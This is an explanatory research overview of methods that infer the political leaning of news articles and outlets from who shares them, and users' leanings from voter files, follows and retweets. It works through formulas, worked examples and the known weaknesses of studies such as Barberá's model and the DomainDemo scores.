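# Inferring the Political Leaning of News from Who Shares It: Methods, Evidence and Risks

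## What does it mean to read political leaning from who shares an article?

Political leaning is a position on a political scale, usually from left to right. Researchers can estimate a news article's leaning from its text, from the judgments of editors or ordinary readers, or from the politics of the people who share it. The last method doesn't require anyone to read the article. Most studies of this method use American data from Facebook and Twitter (now X), and so assume two political camps.

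Suppose a state legislature votes to raise the minimum wage, and two newspapers, the Ledger and the Courier, each publish an article about the vote. Ten people share the Ledger's article, of whom eight vote left and two vote right. Ten other people share the Courier's, of whom two vote left and eight vote right. On a scale from -1 (only the left shares) to +1 (only the right shares), the Ledger's article has an audience score of -0.6 and the Courier's has a score of +0.6. An observer may conclude that most people who shared the Ledger's article were on the left and most who shared the Courier's were on the right.

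The observer cannot conclude from who shared the articles that the Ledger's reporter favoured the raise, or that the Courier's article argues against it, because the two texts could be identical. Ten people is also a very small sample. If each sharer were equally likely to come from either side, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. On a platform with four left-wing users for every right-wing one, eight to two is the split to expect if politics had no effect on sharing.

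### Four things that pass for an article's leaning

People often use the word "bias" without distinguishing between what an article says, what its author intends, whom it appeals to and who shares it.

The political leaning of an article's text is often called its slant. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) measures it by comparing the language of local newspaper articles with speeches in the US Congress, and counts an article as Republican-leaning if its wording is closer to the Republicans'. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgement instead. Two expert raters saw only the headline and text of 3,759 articles and placed each on a seven-point scale based on its vocabulary, its position and the issues it stressed. The researchers then trained a language model on most of those ratings and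 applied it to about a million articles from 2019.

An author's intention is harder to infer, because neither the text nor the list of sharers is enough to establish it. A reporter can mean to be even-handed and still pick up one party's vocabulary, and a columnist can write for people who disagree with the column.

What people read is a better measure of an article's appeal than what they post. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the gap in average slant between the articles that registered Republicans and registered Democrats encountered on Facebook, on a scale from -2.5 to +2.5. The gap was 0.64 for articles that appeared on users' screens, 0.78 for articles they clicked, and 1.15 for articles they shared. People who share are therefore not representative of people who read. Some shared articles without opening the link, and the partisan pattern held among them too, presumably because the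 headline gave them enough information.

Of the four, sharing data directly measure only who shares. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), who worked at Facebook, scored about 226,000 news stories by averaging the stated politics of the people who had shared each one. They warned that this score "is not a measure of political bias or slant of the article". The warning is easy to miss because researchers use similar terms for different things. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier work used "slant", "alignment" and "bias" for related but different quantities, and they chose "skew" for their own.

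An article's audience score can differ widely from the slant of its text. For example, the Associated Press reported that the US government had approved thousands of requests to bring in child brides, and four news sites ran the story word for word under slightly different headlines. Braghieri and colleagues gave the text a slant of zero. They also computed an audience score for each copy, in this case from clicks, which was -0.53 at Business Insider, -0.50 at NBC News, -0.09 at ABC News and +0.55 at the New York Post. Since the author and text were the same, the difference has to come from the outlets and their readers.

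At the outlet level, where one score covers a whole news site, the people who share its articles are still a good guide to the slant of what it publishes. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their text ratings over everything an outlet published, the averages correlated at 0.87 with the scores that Bakshy and colleagues had derived from sharing. But article-level scores, which rate each web address separately, may mostly reflect the outlet rather than the article's content.

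### Two meanings of "spread"

An article's spread can be described by who shared it or by the shape and speed of its path. When one user posts a link and others reshare it, the posts form a tree called a cascade. If a well-known commentator posts the Ledger's article and nine followers reshare it from that post within the hour, the tree is wide and flat. It would be a long, thin chain if the same ten people passed the article along one by one over a week. The audience score is -0.6 in both cases because it depends only on who shared the article, not on the order, the timing or who got the link from whom.

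Cascades, the patterns in which articles spread from user to user, also provide information. Researchers include them in social context, which covers everything about an article's reception rather than its text. But a claim about who shares an article is not evidence about how fast it spreads, or vice versa.

### Why a share might reveal a preference

The method depends on the assumption that people tend to share news that suits their politics. Economists would call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people like from what they choose. If the assumption holds, researchers can infer an article's leaning from the known politics of the people who share it, or a person's politics from the known leaning of the articles they share.

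One reason to infer an article's political leaning from who shares it is that sharing is public. *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (2018) describes sharing as often a form of public endorsement, and people who endorse something in front of friends and colleagues are showing them which side they are on. But people also share to signal ability. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) examines this motive and cites a statistical model of sharing on Twitter/X in which it was the most important one. Someone who wants to look sharp may choose a surprising story over one that fits their politics. Sharing the same link may also mean different things on Facebook, where networks consist largely of people who already know each other, and on Twitter, where audiences are more mixed.

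The other reason is homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who resemble them. Bakshy and colleagues studied Facebook users who stated their politics and found that, on average, 23% of their friends who also stated theirs were on the opposite side. If liberals had received their news from random users, about 45% of it would have been "cross-cutting", meaning news with an audience mainly on the other side, compared with 23% of the news their friends actually shared. For conservatives, the figures were 40% and 34%. An article that enters one camp's network thus reaches mostly people in that camp, so most of the people who can share it again are also in that camp.

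Homophily strengthens the signal but makes it harder to interpret, because people can choose only among the articles that reach them. Braghieri and colleagues found that the articles appearing in users' feeds accounted for 83% of the partisan gap in clicks. When an article's sharers lean heavily to one side, that may reflect what Facebook and their friends showed them as much as what they liked. This hardly matters for predicting which camp an article will circulate in, but it does matter for inferring what the sharers believe.

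### An early test

An, Quercia and Crowcroft (2014), in *Partisan Sharing*, put the assumption to a direct test when most research still looked at what people read or watched. Their data came from volunteers who had installed a personality-test application on Facebook. Between April and September 2010, 12,495 of these users posted 44,999 articles from 37 US news sites. The researchers used software to pick out the political articles, about 16,700 of them, and gave each one the label of its site: liberal, conservative or centre. For each user they then computed

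net partisan skew = ln(number of conservative articles) − ln(number of liberal articles)

with a term set to zero where the count was zero. A skew of 0 means balance, and a skew of +1 means about 2.7 conservative articles for every liberal one.

The distribution had two peaks, one on each side. As a check, An and colleagues looked at users who had stated their politics and posted at least four political articles. Only 233 users qualified (149 liberals and 84 conservatives). The liberals shared about 6.2 like-minded articles for each opposing one, and the conservatives about 3.5. The pattern disappeared for entertainment and other soft news, where conservatives also shared mainly from liberal outlets. This test therefore supports the assumption only for political news.

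The study is old and had weaknesses from the start. Two thirds of the full sample posted only one article, and the median user was 23 years old. It gave each article the label of its site. An and colleagues had no data on why people shared articles, so a link posted in mockery counted the same as one posted in agreement. Because the logarithm of one is zero, the formula also gives a user with no opposing articles the same score as a user with one. This casts some doubt on the finding that heavier sharers were more partisan (a correlation of 0.41), since a user who shares from only one side scores 1.4 after four articles and 3.0 after twenty without becoming any more one-sided.

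In a later study, Braghieri and colleagues avoided the site-label problem by using slant ratings of the articles' text. They found that liberal Facebook users in 2019 shared left-leaning articles around three times as often as moderate ones and almost never shared right-leaning ones. Conservatives did the reverse. The figures cover only articles with at least 100 public shares, and Facebook had inferred the users' politics from the political pages they liked.

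One experiment conflicts with the assumption that people share news that matches their politics. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants rated how willing they would be to share headlines. Only political moderates showed a statistically significant preference for headlines that matched their own position. Liberals and conservatives showed limited favouritism towards their own side and consistently preferred centrist headlines. The difference may arise because a survey makes everyone rate every headline, while on a real platform people post only the few things they care about, and many never post political news. If so, the assumption holds for people who actually share political news, which is enough for an audience score, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the public at large.

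### What the scores are checked against

Researchers usually test such methods by comparing their results with reference labels, which are left, centre or right ratings from editors, raters or crowds. Two American services supply many of these labels.

AllSides, a company that started in 2012, sorts outlets into five categories. Its *Editorial Philosophy* uses a scale from -6 to +6, on which Center runs from -0.99 to +0.99 and Left is -3 or lower. Under a procedure that AllSides (2026) introduced in February, two reviewers each from the left, centre and right independently rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles drawn at random from an outlet's homepage. AllSides averages their ratings, giving articles more weight than headlines. It also runs blind surveys, in which members of the public rate content without knowing the brand. One such survey covered five outlets and had 543 participants (AllSides,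 2025). AllSides acknowledges that these surveys capture a small sample at one moment and leave out photographs, so it often combines them with other methods.

Labels of this kind can change substantially. The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site, was the first outlet to go through the six-reviewer procedure, and its rating moved three categories, from Lean Right to Left. An algorithm that placed The Bulwark on the left would be judged wrong under the old label and right under the new one.

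Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that dates from 2015, rates outlets with a weighted sum of four scores. According to its *Methodology*, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 news stories and score the outlet from -10 to +10 on each of four counts: the economic system it favours (35% of the total), its stance on social values (35%), the balance of its straight news (15%) and its editorials (15%). In the site's worked example, scores of -2.5, -7.5, -5 and 0 give a total of about -4.25, or "Left-Center". Because economics and social values make up 70% of the total, an outlet with -7.5 on both would land at -5.25, in the "Left" band, even with a perfect 0 for news balance and editorials. The scale fits US politics best, as the site says, and its primary editor makes the final decision.

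Critics doubt that anyone can do this job neutrally. In *Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review report, the journalism scholar Joan Donovan describes some of these organisations as "a referee in a game that has very few rules". AllSides also earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including Newsweek, which it rates.

A more basic problem with using these labels to grade an audience score is that the raters judge mainly what an outlet publishes, while the score describes who shares it. When the two disagree, either may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. Even careful raters don't agree very closely. Ratings from the two experts whom Braghieri and colleagues hired correlated at 0.56 before a third reader settled the cases where they disagreed on direction, and at 0.72 afterwards. Crowd workers' ratings in an earlier study correlated at 0.23.

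### Who uses the scores

Researchers use audience scores to study who engages with news. *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media* (2021) scored each tweet from a news outlet by the average leaning of the people who retweeted it, to measure how politically diverse its audience was. Outside auditors of platforms use audience scores too. To find out which of Facebook's advertising interests work as stand-ins for party, Sapiezynski and colleagues averaged the audience scores of the websites popular among people with a given interest. Designers of news recommenders need a leaning for every item before they can offer readers a political mix.

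Campaigns care more about a person's political leaning than an article's. After Facebook removed the option to target ads by political affiliation, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that advertisers spent millions of dollars before the 2022 midterm elections on ads that targeted or excluded people by interests with a strong partisan or racial skew. Campaigns could use sharing histories in the same way. In 2014, An and colleagues suggested that campaigns look for users who had shared only a few political articles, since they might be undecided, or for committed partisans with many undecided friends.

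## How is a user's leaning estimated when the user has not stated it?

To compute an audience score, researchers need to know the politics of at least some of the people who share news, but most people never state theirs. Researchers instead estimate people's leanings from voter records, the accounts they follow, what they retweet and write, or only the links they share.

Mistakes in estimating users' leanings carry over into the articles' scores. If a method puts one user in ten on the wrong side at random, the Ledger's article from the earlier example, with a true audience score of -0.6, will score -0.48 on average. Random mistakes pull every score towards zero. Mistakes that mostly affect one side shift the scores to the left or right, which is harder to notice.

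### Matching accounts to voter records

US states keep lists of registered voters, and commercial firms combine them into national files. In *DomainDemo*, Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom their team matched to such a file. The team found 290 million accounts in a random 10% of all tweets posted between January 2014 and March 2017. They compared the names and locations in the accounts' profiles with a file from TargetSmart, a political data firm. If a full name had fewer than ten exact matches, they checked the location and accepted a match only if the name was unique in that city or state, both on Twitter and in the voter file.

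A Jane Smith in Chicago would almost certainly fail this test, and so would anyone who tweets under a pseudonym. The strictness also helps by removing many bots and company accounts.

The file has no party registration for 20 states, where 42.7% of the panel lives. Yang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on TargetSmart's estimate of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. They count anyone below 0.35 as a Republican, anyone above 0.65 as a Democrat and the rest as independents. Among people registered with one of the two parties, this classification matched their registration 94% of the time.

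The 94% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because TargetSmart uses party registration as one input to its estimate, which makes some agreement automatic. The comparison is also impossible in the 20 states without party registration. And because the estimate and the registration come from the same voter file, comparing them can't detect a Twitter account that belongs to a different person with the same name. The Pew Research Center did find the estimates reasonably accurate, and they are consistent with county election results. But the voter file dates from October 2017 and the tweets run from 2011 to 2022, so a person who changed sides during that period has the wrong label for some of those years.

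The panel is younger and whiter than registered voters as a whole, and has slightly too few men and Republicans. It is still the best source for American users, because it doesn't depend on how they behave online. Few other countries could produce such a panel. Britain's electoral register, for example, doesn't record party affiliation. In *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, Kurnaz and Hale (2022) instead collected results that British users had posted from voting-advice websites, which match people's answers on policy questions to parties. They scored each user by subtracting their match with Labour from their match with the Conservatives, and ended up with 1,760 usable accounts.

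### Whom people follow

Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, used a signal that was available for far more people and in any country where politicians were on Twitter. The method estimates ideal points, which are positions on a political scale, from the political accounts that people follow. It assumes that users prefer accounts close to their own views, since attention is scarce and opposing opinions are unpleasant to read. But people also follow accounts because they are famous, and some people follow far more politicians than others. Barberá's model allows for both:

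P(user i follows account j) = logit⁻¹(α_j + β_i − γ(θ_i − φ_j)²)

- θ_i is the user's ideal point, and φ_j is the account's.
- α_j is the account's popularity.
- β_i is the user's interest in politics, which raises the chance of following any political account.
- γ sets how steeply the chance falls with distance.
- logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

Take a little-known left-wing member of Congress (φ = −1, α = −2) and a famous right-wing one (φ = +1, α = +2), with β = 0 and γ = 1. For a user at −1, the sum in the brackets is −2 − 0 = −2 for the left-wing member and 2 − 4 = −2 for the right-wing one. The user has a 12% chance of following either, because fame exactly makes up for distance. Users elsewhere on the scale have different chances:

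| User's ideal point | Chance of following the little-known left-wing member | Chance of following the famous right-wing member |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 5% | 73% |
| +1 | 0.2% | 88% |

Researchers see who follows whom and have to infer users' positions from that. Suppose a user follows the little-known member and not the famous one. The probability of that pattern is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.105, for a left-wing user at −1, and only about 0.0003 for a user at +1, which makes it some 350 times as likely for the left-wing user. If someone follows only the famous member, the odds favour +1 over −1 by about eight to one, but +1 and 0 are hard to tell apart. Following an obscure politician is therefore much more informative than following a famous one.

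Barberá estimated all of these quantities from the data. Follows alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 1 to every ideal point or swapping left and right leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Barberá therefore fixed the centre and spread of the scale, and started the estimates for left-wing politicians at −1 and for right-wing ones at +1. To save computing time, Barberá first estimated the political accounts' positions from 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them, then placed all the users one at a time.

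The results for politicians were close to those from roll-call votes, the recorded votes political scientists usually use to estimate legislators' positions. The correlation was 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate, but much of this reflects the gap between the parties. It was 0.55 among Republicans and 0.61 among Democrats, so the model is better at separating the parties than at ranking politicians within them.

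To test the estimates for ordinary users, Barberá matched 2,707 accounts to campaign donation records. Of the users estimated to be to the right of the median voter, 90% had given to Republicans, and of those estimated to be to the left, 98% had given to Democrats. The error was about 5%, but it is probably larger for typical users, who are less politically committed than donors.

The model did less well in some European countries. It placed Britain's Liberal Democrats in almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time, and put Germany's Die Linke nearer the centre than experts do. Barberá attributes this to the use of a single scale, which combines economic and social disagreements that largely coincide in the United States but not in most of Europe. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), a study of German Twitter, uses the same kind of data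 to derive political positions in more than one dimension.

### A faster way to the same scale

Barberá's model takes a lot of computing for hundreds of thousands of users. Many researchers use correspondence analysis instead, which *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) describes as a relative of principal component analysis for categorical data. *Social media polarization reflects shifting political alliances in Pakistan* (2023) sets out the steps, using retweets of members of parliament in place of follows:

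1. Build a table with a row for each user and a column for each politician. Each cell holds the number of times the user retweeted the politician (or, with follows, a 1 or a 0).
2. Divide every cell by the grand total, which gives shares P_ij, and add up each row (r_i) and each column (c_j). If politics had no influence, the cell for user i and politician j would hold about r_i × c_j. Replace each cell with its scaled deviation from that figure, (P_ij − r_i c_j)/√(r_i c_j).
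3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard operation that breaks a table into separate patterns and orders them by how much of the table they account for. The strongest pattern gives every user and every politician a coordinate.

If a politician receives half of all retweets in the table and a user makes one in a thousand of them, that user's retweets of that politician are expected to make up 0.0005 of the total, and the analysis uses only the excess or shortfall. This correction serves the same purpose as α and β in Barberá's model. But correspondence analysis does not assign a probability to each choice, so it does not readily measure how uncertain a user's position is. The coordinate of a user with three follows therefore appears as reliable as that of a user with three hundred.

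With either method, the researcher's choice of accounts determines what the scale measures. People also cluster by region, age and taste, so a table full of athletes and musicians would produce a scale of something other than politics. Barberá therefore used only 318 accounts for the United States, all belonging to politicians, parties, news outlets, journalists and similar political voices.

### What people retweet and how they describe themselves

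Some people follow their opponents to keep an eye on them. Wong, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Political Leaning from Tweets, Retweets, and Retweeters*, argue that a retweet is a clearer sign of approval than a follow, and it is easier to collect. The two signals agree well where researchers have both. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) fitted a model like Barberá's to retweets, and its scores for 32,000 users correlated at 0.91 with scores from follows.

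Wong and colleagues collected 119 million tweets about the 2012 US presidential election and scored the 1,000 accounts that people retweeted most. They assumed that people express the same opinions in their own tweets as in their retweets. During a debate, for example, the average leaning of what people write, which software judged from the wording, should match the average leaning of the accounts they retweet. That gave only 12 equations, one for each campaign event, for 1,000 unknown scores. Wong and colleagues narrowed down the solutions by also assuming that accounts with many retweeters in common lean the same way. Their scores x minimise

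‖Ax − y‖² + λ Σ W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

Here y contains the average leaning of people's own tweets at each event, and A contains each account's weight in the retweets at that event. W_ij is larger when accounts i and j share more retweeters, and λ sets how much that overlap counts. Wong and colleagues fixed Barack Obama's campaign account at −1 and Mitt Romney's at +1.

Twelve human judges labelled 100 of the accounts, and the method classified 94 of them correctly. Classifying the accounts by the wording of their tweets alone got 78 right, and calling every account liberal would have got 67. The 94% figure applies only to prominent accounts. Wong and colleagues gave each ordinary user the average score of the prominent accounts they had retweeted. They scored only users who had retweeted those accounts at least ten times, which left 232,000 of the 9.92 million users in their data.

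This kind of averaging is still common. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) calls it typical to link users to politically labelled media and politicians. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) uses averaging to score users each month, leaving out retweets that match no labelled source.

Jiang, Ren and Ferrara (2022), in *Retweet-BERT*, combined retweets with the short biographies on Twitter profiles. A language model turns each biography into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training on the retweet network then moves the vectors of users who retweet each other closer together than those of users who don't. Finally, a classifier learns to tell left from right using the vectors of users who already have a label. Jiang and colleagues tested it on tweets about COVID-19 and tweets about the US presidential election,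 both from 2020. It reached a macro-F1 of 96% on the first and 97% on the second. (The F1 score combines two kinds of error, wrongly assigning users to a side and missing users who belong there, and macro-F1 averages it over both sides.)

Those figures depend on how Jiang and colleagues labeled users. They labeled a user left-leaning if the user's biography had more left-wing hashtags, such as #Resist, than right-wing ones, such as #MAGA. They could also label a user by averaging the AllSides ratings of the news outlets the user had retweeted, mentioned or linked to at least twice. Two links to the New York Times were enough to label someone left-leaning, and two to Fox News were enough to label someone right-leaning. Together, the two rules covered about 34% of users in the COVID-19 data.

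A model that uses biographies can easily classify users who have a party hashtag in theirs. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues took 100 random users without labels and judged their politics by hand. They could not determine the leaning of 15. The model still did well on the other 85, with a macro-F1 of 93%, but it has only two categories, so it assigns even people like those 15 to a side.

The labels cause another problem for scoring news. Many of them are based on the AllSides ratings of the outlets that people shared, so an audience score that uses these labels will partly reproduce those ratings. Agreement between the score and AllSides would therefore be unsurprising.

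Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that earlier studies reported accuracies nearly 30% higher than one could expect for general Twitter users, because researchers had tested on users who were easy to classify. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, noted that prediction from posts had still worked only for people who publicly called themselves liberal or conservative.

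Researchers can raise accuracy by declining to classify doubtful cases. Kurnaz and Hale reached an F1 of 0.86 when they classified every British test user from followed accounts alone, and 0.95 when they left 41% of users as "unknown". An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of users it covers. A classifier's confidence that a user is on the left or right also doesn't measure how far left or right the user is. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023), which spread party labels from politicians through retweet networks in eight countries, gives this warning about its own scores.

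Large language models can now judge the posts themselves. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to infer leanings from individual posts and combined the results for 6,123 accounts. Only 208 of these accounts came out in the centre. Testing such models still requires good labels. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) labelled Reddit users by whether their contributions had a positive average score in a Republican or a Democratic forum. The majority view of human annotators matched those labels 92% of the time, but people who post in party forums are again the easy ones to classify.

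### Placing politicians, users and outlets on one scale

Eady, Bonneau and colleagues (2024), in *News Sharing on Social Media*, do without labels for either users or outlets. Their data are a table of how often each person linked to each of 220 national news sites. Some rows are easy to read: Senator Ted Cruz shared 464 stories from Fox News and one from the Huffington Post, while Senator Bernie Sanders shared one and 110. The model extends this to everyone at once. In Barberá's letters, the expected number of links from user i to outlet m is

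exp(β_i + α_m − (θ_i − ζ_m)²)

where β_i is how much news the user shares, α_m is the outlet's popularity, θ_i is the user's position and ζ_m is the outlet's. If a user shares 50 stories from an outlet at exactly his or her own position, the model predicts about 18 from an equally popular outlet one unit away and about one from an outlet two units away. Actual counts vary around these predictions, and the model estimates separately for each outlet how much they vary. A link to a partisan site can therefore count for more than a link to a mainstream one that all sorts of people share.

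Eady and colleagues left out links in quote tweets, which are reposts with a comment added, because people often use quote tweets to criticise or mock. The excluded links made up 26% of the links from ordinary users. The method still counts a link shared mockingly in a plain post as a normal share.

For members of Congress, the estimates correlated at 0.96 with positions from roll-call votes. The main version of the model uses the politicians' party membership, but a version without it still separated the parties with an overlap of only 3%. Within parties, the correlations ranged from 0.51 for House Democrats to 0.76 for Senate Democrats. The link-based estimates were more believable than roll-call scores for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other progressives known as "the Squad". Roll-call scores place them in the middle of the Democratic Party, while their links place them to the left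 of 99% of Congress.

Eady and colleagues ran the harder test, on ordinary users, with a 2016 survey whose respondents had provided their Twitter names. The positions estimated from the links respondents shared correlated at 0.73 on average with their views on issues, self-described ideology and strength of party attachment. Those three measures correlated with each other at only 0.64, so the link-based estimates did about as well as one could hope. But the test covered just 481 of the 1,341 respondents who had tweeted during the campaign, because the others had shared fewer than five national news stories.

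A user's estimated position also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Many politically engaged users appeared further left than any Democrat in Congress when researchers used the links they shared, but no such group appeared when researchers used the accounts the same users followed. Because the two measures disagree, researchers can't assume that either one shows a person's true ideology.

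### Who is left out

Most Twitter users followed too few political accounts for these methods to estimate their leaning. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, checked whether a random sample of 1.4 million users followed any of 2,624 American politicians, pundits and news organisations. About 60% followed none, and only 23% followed three or more. The researchers could estimate an ideology for just 13% of the sample. Barberá's filters were stricter still and kept 301,537 of the 32.9 million accounts that followed at least one of the American political accounts. Methods that use retweets are also limited by sparse data. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), the performance of a method that uses only retweets fell sharply in a test that varied the number of retweets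 per user.

Leaving out users whose leaning can't be estimated matters much less for an audience score than for claims about users in general, because people who share nothing don't enter the score anyway. The 13% of users whom Wojcieszak and colleagues could place made 86% of the sample's shares of posts from the political and media accounts studied. But among the users whom Wong and colleagues scored in 2012, liberals made up more than 80% of the least active group and about half of the most active tenth, so dropping less active users changed the balance between left and right.

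Voter records can indicate the leaning of users who reveal little on Twitter, but only if they are Americans who tweet under their own names. For other users, Kurnaz and Hale tried to infer leaning from tweets with every political word removed. They reached an F1 of 0.90 from that text alone, but only by leaving 56% of the users unclassified.

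## How are shares turned into a score for a news outlet?

Once researchers know the politics of enough users, they can score a news site by comparing how many users on each side post links to it. Raw counts are misleading if one side has more users than the other, so researchers usually compare rates. Yang and colleagues published the largest set of such scores as part of DomainDemo, the dataset built on their panel of Twitter users matched to US voter records.

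### Comparing rates instead of counts

Yang and colleagues collected the links that panel members shared between May 2011 and April 2022, including links in retweets and quote tweets. They reduced each link to its domain, such as nytimes.com, and kept every domain that at least 50 different users had shared. They then scored each one with

P = (r/R − d/D) / (r/R + d/D)

- r and d are the numbers of Republican and Democratic users who shared the site at least once.
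- R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic users who shared any site at all.

Independents don't enter the formula. As before, scores run from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

Suppose the panel has 1,000 Republican and 2,000 Democratic sharers, and 60 people from each party post links to a site. Those 60 are 6% of the Republicans but only 3% of the Democrats, so the site's score is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.06 + 0.03), or +0.33. Using raw counts instead would give a score of 0. To score 0 by share of each party, a site in this panel would need twice as many Democratic sharers as Republican ones.

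On a platform with four left-wing users for every right-wing one, the same correction changes the Ledger's score from −0.6 in the first example to 0, and the Courier's from +0.6 to +0.88.

The formula (1 + P)/(1 − P) converts a score P back into a ratio of how likely Republicans are to share the site compared with Democrats. At +0.33, Republicans are twice as likely to share it. At +0.6 they are four times as likely, at +0.8 nine times and at +0.9 nineteen times. A difference of 0.1 therefore changes the ratio by a much larger factor near the ends of the scale than in the middle.

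Because the formula counts users, not links, a few very active accounts can't determine a site's score. If nine people post a site once each and a tenth posts it 91 times, the tenth person makes 91% of the links but counts as only one of ten users. DomainDemo also gives each site a Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone shares the site equally and would be 0.81 in this example. The drawback is that someone who linked to a site once in 2012 counts as much as someone who linked to it every day for ten years.

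The baseline corrects for how many users each side has, but not for how many different sites those users share. If the average Republican linked to 20 different sites and the average Democrat to 10, a typical site would score +0.33 even if politics had no influence on which sites people chose. DomainDemo includes the average number of different sites each group shared, so researchers can check for this.

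Local news raises a similar problem. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 Republicans and 200 of the 2,000 Democrats live in one state, and 10% of each group there post links to a local newspaper. If nobody outside the state shares it, its sharers are 4% of all Republicans and 1% of all Democrats, for a score of +0.6. Counting only the state's users would give a score of 0.

Yang and colleagues provide a second measure that can flag such sites. It compares the share of a site's sharers who live in each state (f) with the share of the whole panel who live there (F), and adds up f × log₂(f/F) over all states. The result is 0 if the site's sharers are spread across states in the same proportions as the panel, and 3 if they all live in a state with one eighth of the panel. DomainDemo also counts sharers by state and party together, so researchers can use a separate baseline for each state.

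The scores cover 129,127 domains, more than ten times as many as earlier datasets. Any kind of site could qualify, not only news outlets. Scores for the least shared sites are imprecise. If the two parties were equally large in the panel, a site with 50 partisan sharers and a true score of 0 could easily score anywhere between −0.28 and +0.28.

### Two earlier scores

For their 2015 Facebook score, Bakshy and colleagues converted users' self-reported political labels into numbers from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and averaged the numbers over the people who shared each article. An article shared by three liberals (−1 each), one moderate (0) and one conservative (+1) scores −0.4. They then averaged the article scores for each site, which put Fox News at +0.80 and the Huffington Post at −0.65.

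The Facebook score takes account of how strongly people lean, while DomainDemo treats all Republicans alike, so similar numbers on the two scales mean different things. An audience made up entirely of people who call themselves conservative, but not very conservative, scores +1 on the Facebook scale, where the maximum is +2. The Facebook score also isn't adjusted for how many liberals and conservatives use the platform, so sixty of each always average out at 0. Because the calculation scores articles first, a user who shares 30 of a site's articles influences the site's score 30 times.

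Bakshy and colleagues reported that 9% of US Facebook users state their politics. A later post about the same research, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), gave the figure as 25% of active US adults, or 10.1 million people. Men were more likely to state their politics than women (31% against 22%), as were people who logged in on more days. The researchers thought it plausible that people who state their politics were also more interested in politics than most Facebook users. The score is therefore a good description of who shares news among people who state their politics, but a less certain one of everybody else.

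The score in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) is much closer to DomainDemo's. It compares the fraction of registered Republicans who shared a site on Twitter with the fraction of registered Democrats who did, and leaves out domains with fewer than 50 shares. Robertson and colleagues used the scores to audit Google search results collected from 187 volunteers, and found that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top.

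Two members of that team, Kenneth Joseph and David Lazer, later worked on DomainDemo. Its main scores use the voter file's estimates of how people vote, but the dataset includes a second version based on party registration.

| Score | Platform | What it counts | Source of the sharers' politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Facebook | Sharers of each article, averaged over a site's articles | Users' own profiles |
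| Robertson and colleagues | Twitter | Share of each party's voters who posted the site | Party registration |
| Yang and colleagues (DomainDemo) | Twitter | Share of each party's users who posted the site | Estimates from voter records |

### Placing outlets when nobody's politics are known

Researchers can also place outlets without knowing the politics of a single user, as Stefanov, Darwish and Nakov (2019) did in *Predicting the Topical Stance of Media and Popular Twitter Users*. They relied on the fact that people who agree with each other tend to retweet the same accounts. Their data were tweets about eight divisive American topics, including gun control, immigration and vaccines. They followed the same steps for each topic:

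1. Take the 1,000 most active users and count how often each of them retweeted every account.
2. Compare the users pair by pair. Two users who retweet the same accounts in the same proportions have a similarity of 1, and two users with no account in common have a similarity of 0.
3. Place the users on a flat map, with similar users close together, and let a clustering algorithm find the dense groups. Keep the two largest.
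4. Train a classifier on the users in those two groups, and use it to assign others who retweeted at least five accounts. Discard any assignment in which the classifier's confidence is 80% or less.
5. Score each outlet by how much each group links to it.

The fourth step classifies many more users, but almost all remain unclassified. Of the 973,206 people who tweeted about gun control, clustering assigned 813 to a group, and classification raised the total to 11,281, or about 1%. When Stefanov and colleagues tested the classifier on clustered users they had held back, it assigned more than 95% of them to the right group. They point out that this shows only that the classifier had learned the clusters, which consist of unusually active users.

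The last step was to calculate a valence score, 2a/(a + b) − 1, where a and b are the fractions of each group's links that went to the outlet. This equals (a − b)/(a + b), which is DomainDemo's calculation with links instead of users.

Counting links means that one viral article can swamp an outlet's score. Suppose one group links to ten of an outlet's articles 50 times each, while the other group links to a single article 2,000 times. If the groups post equally many links overall, the score is −0.6, on the side of the group that shared only one article. Stefanov and colleagues therefore replaced each article's count with its natural logarithm plus one. The ten articles then contribute about 49 and the viral one about 9, and the score changes to roughly +0.7. (They give 0.88 for the same example, which would require the groups' totals to differ.)

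The algorithm finds two groups but doesn't identify which is the left. The sign of each topic's scores is arbitrary, so Stefanov and colleagues had to reverse some signs to make the scores consistent across topics. Someone who knows the politics of at least a few outlets has to label the groups.

The two groups may not be the left and the right. On vaccines, the Daily Wire, which Media Bias/Fact Check rated as right-wing, scored in the same band as the Guardian, probably because the algorithm had separated supporters of vaccination from opponents.

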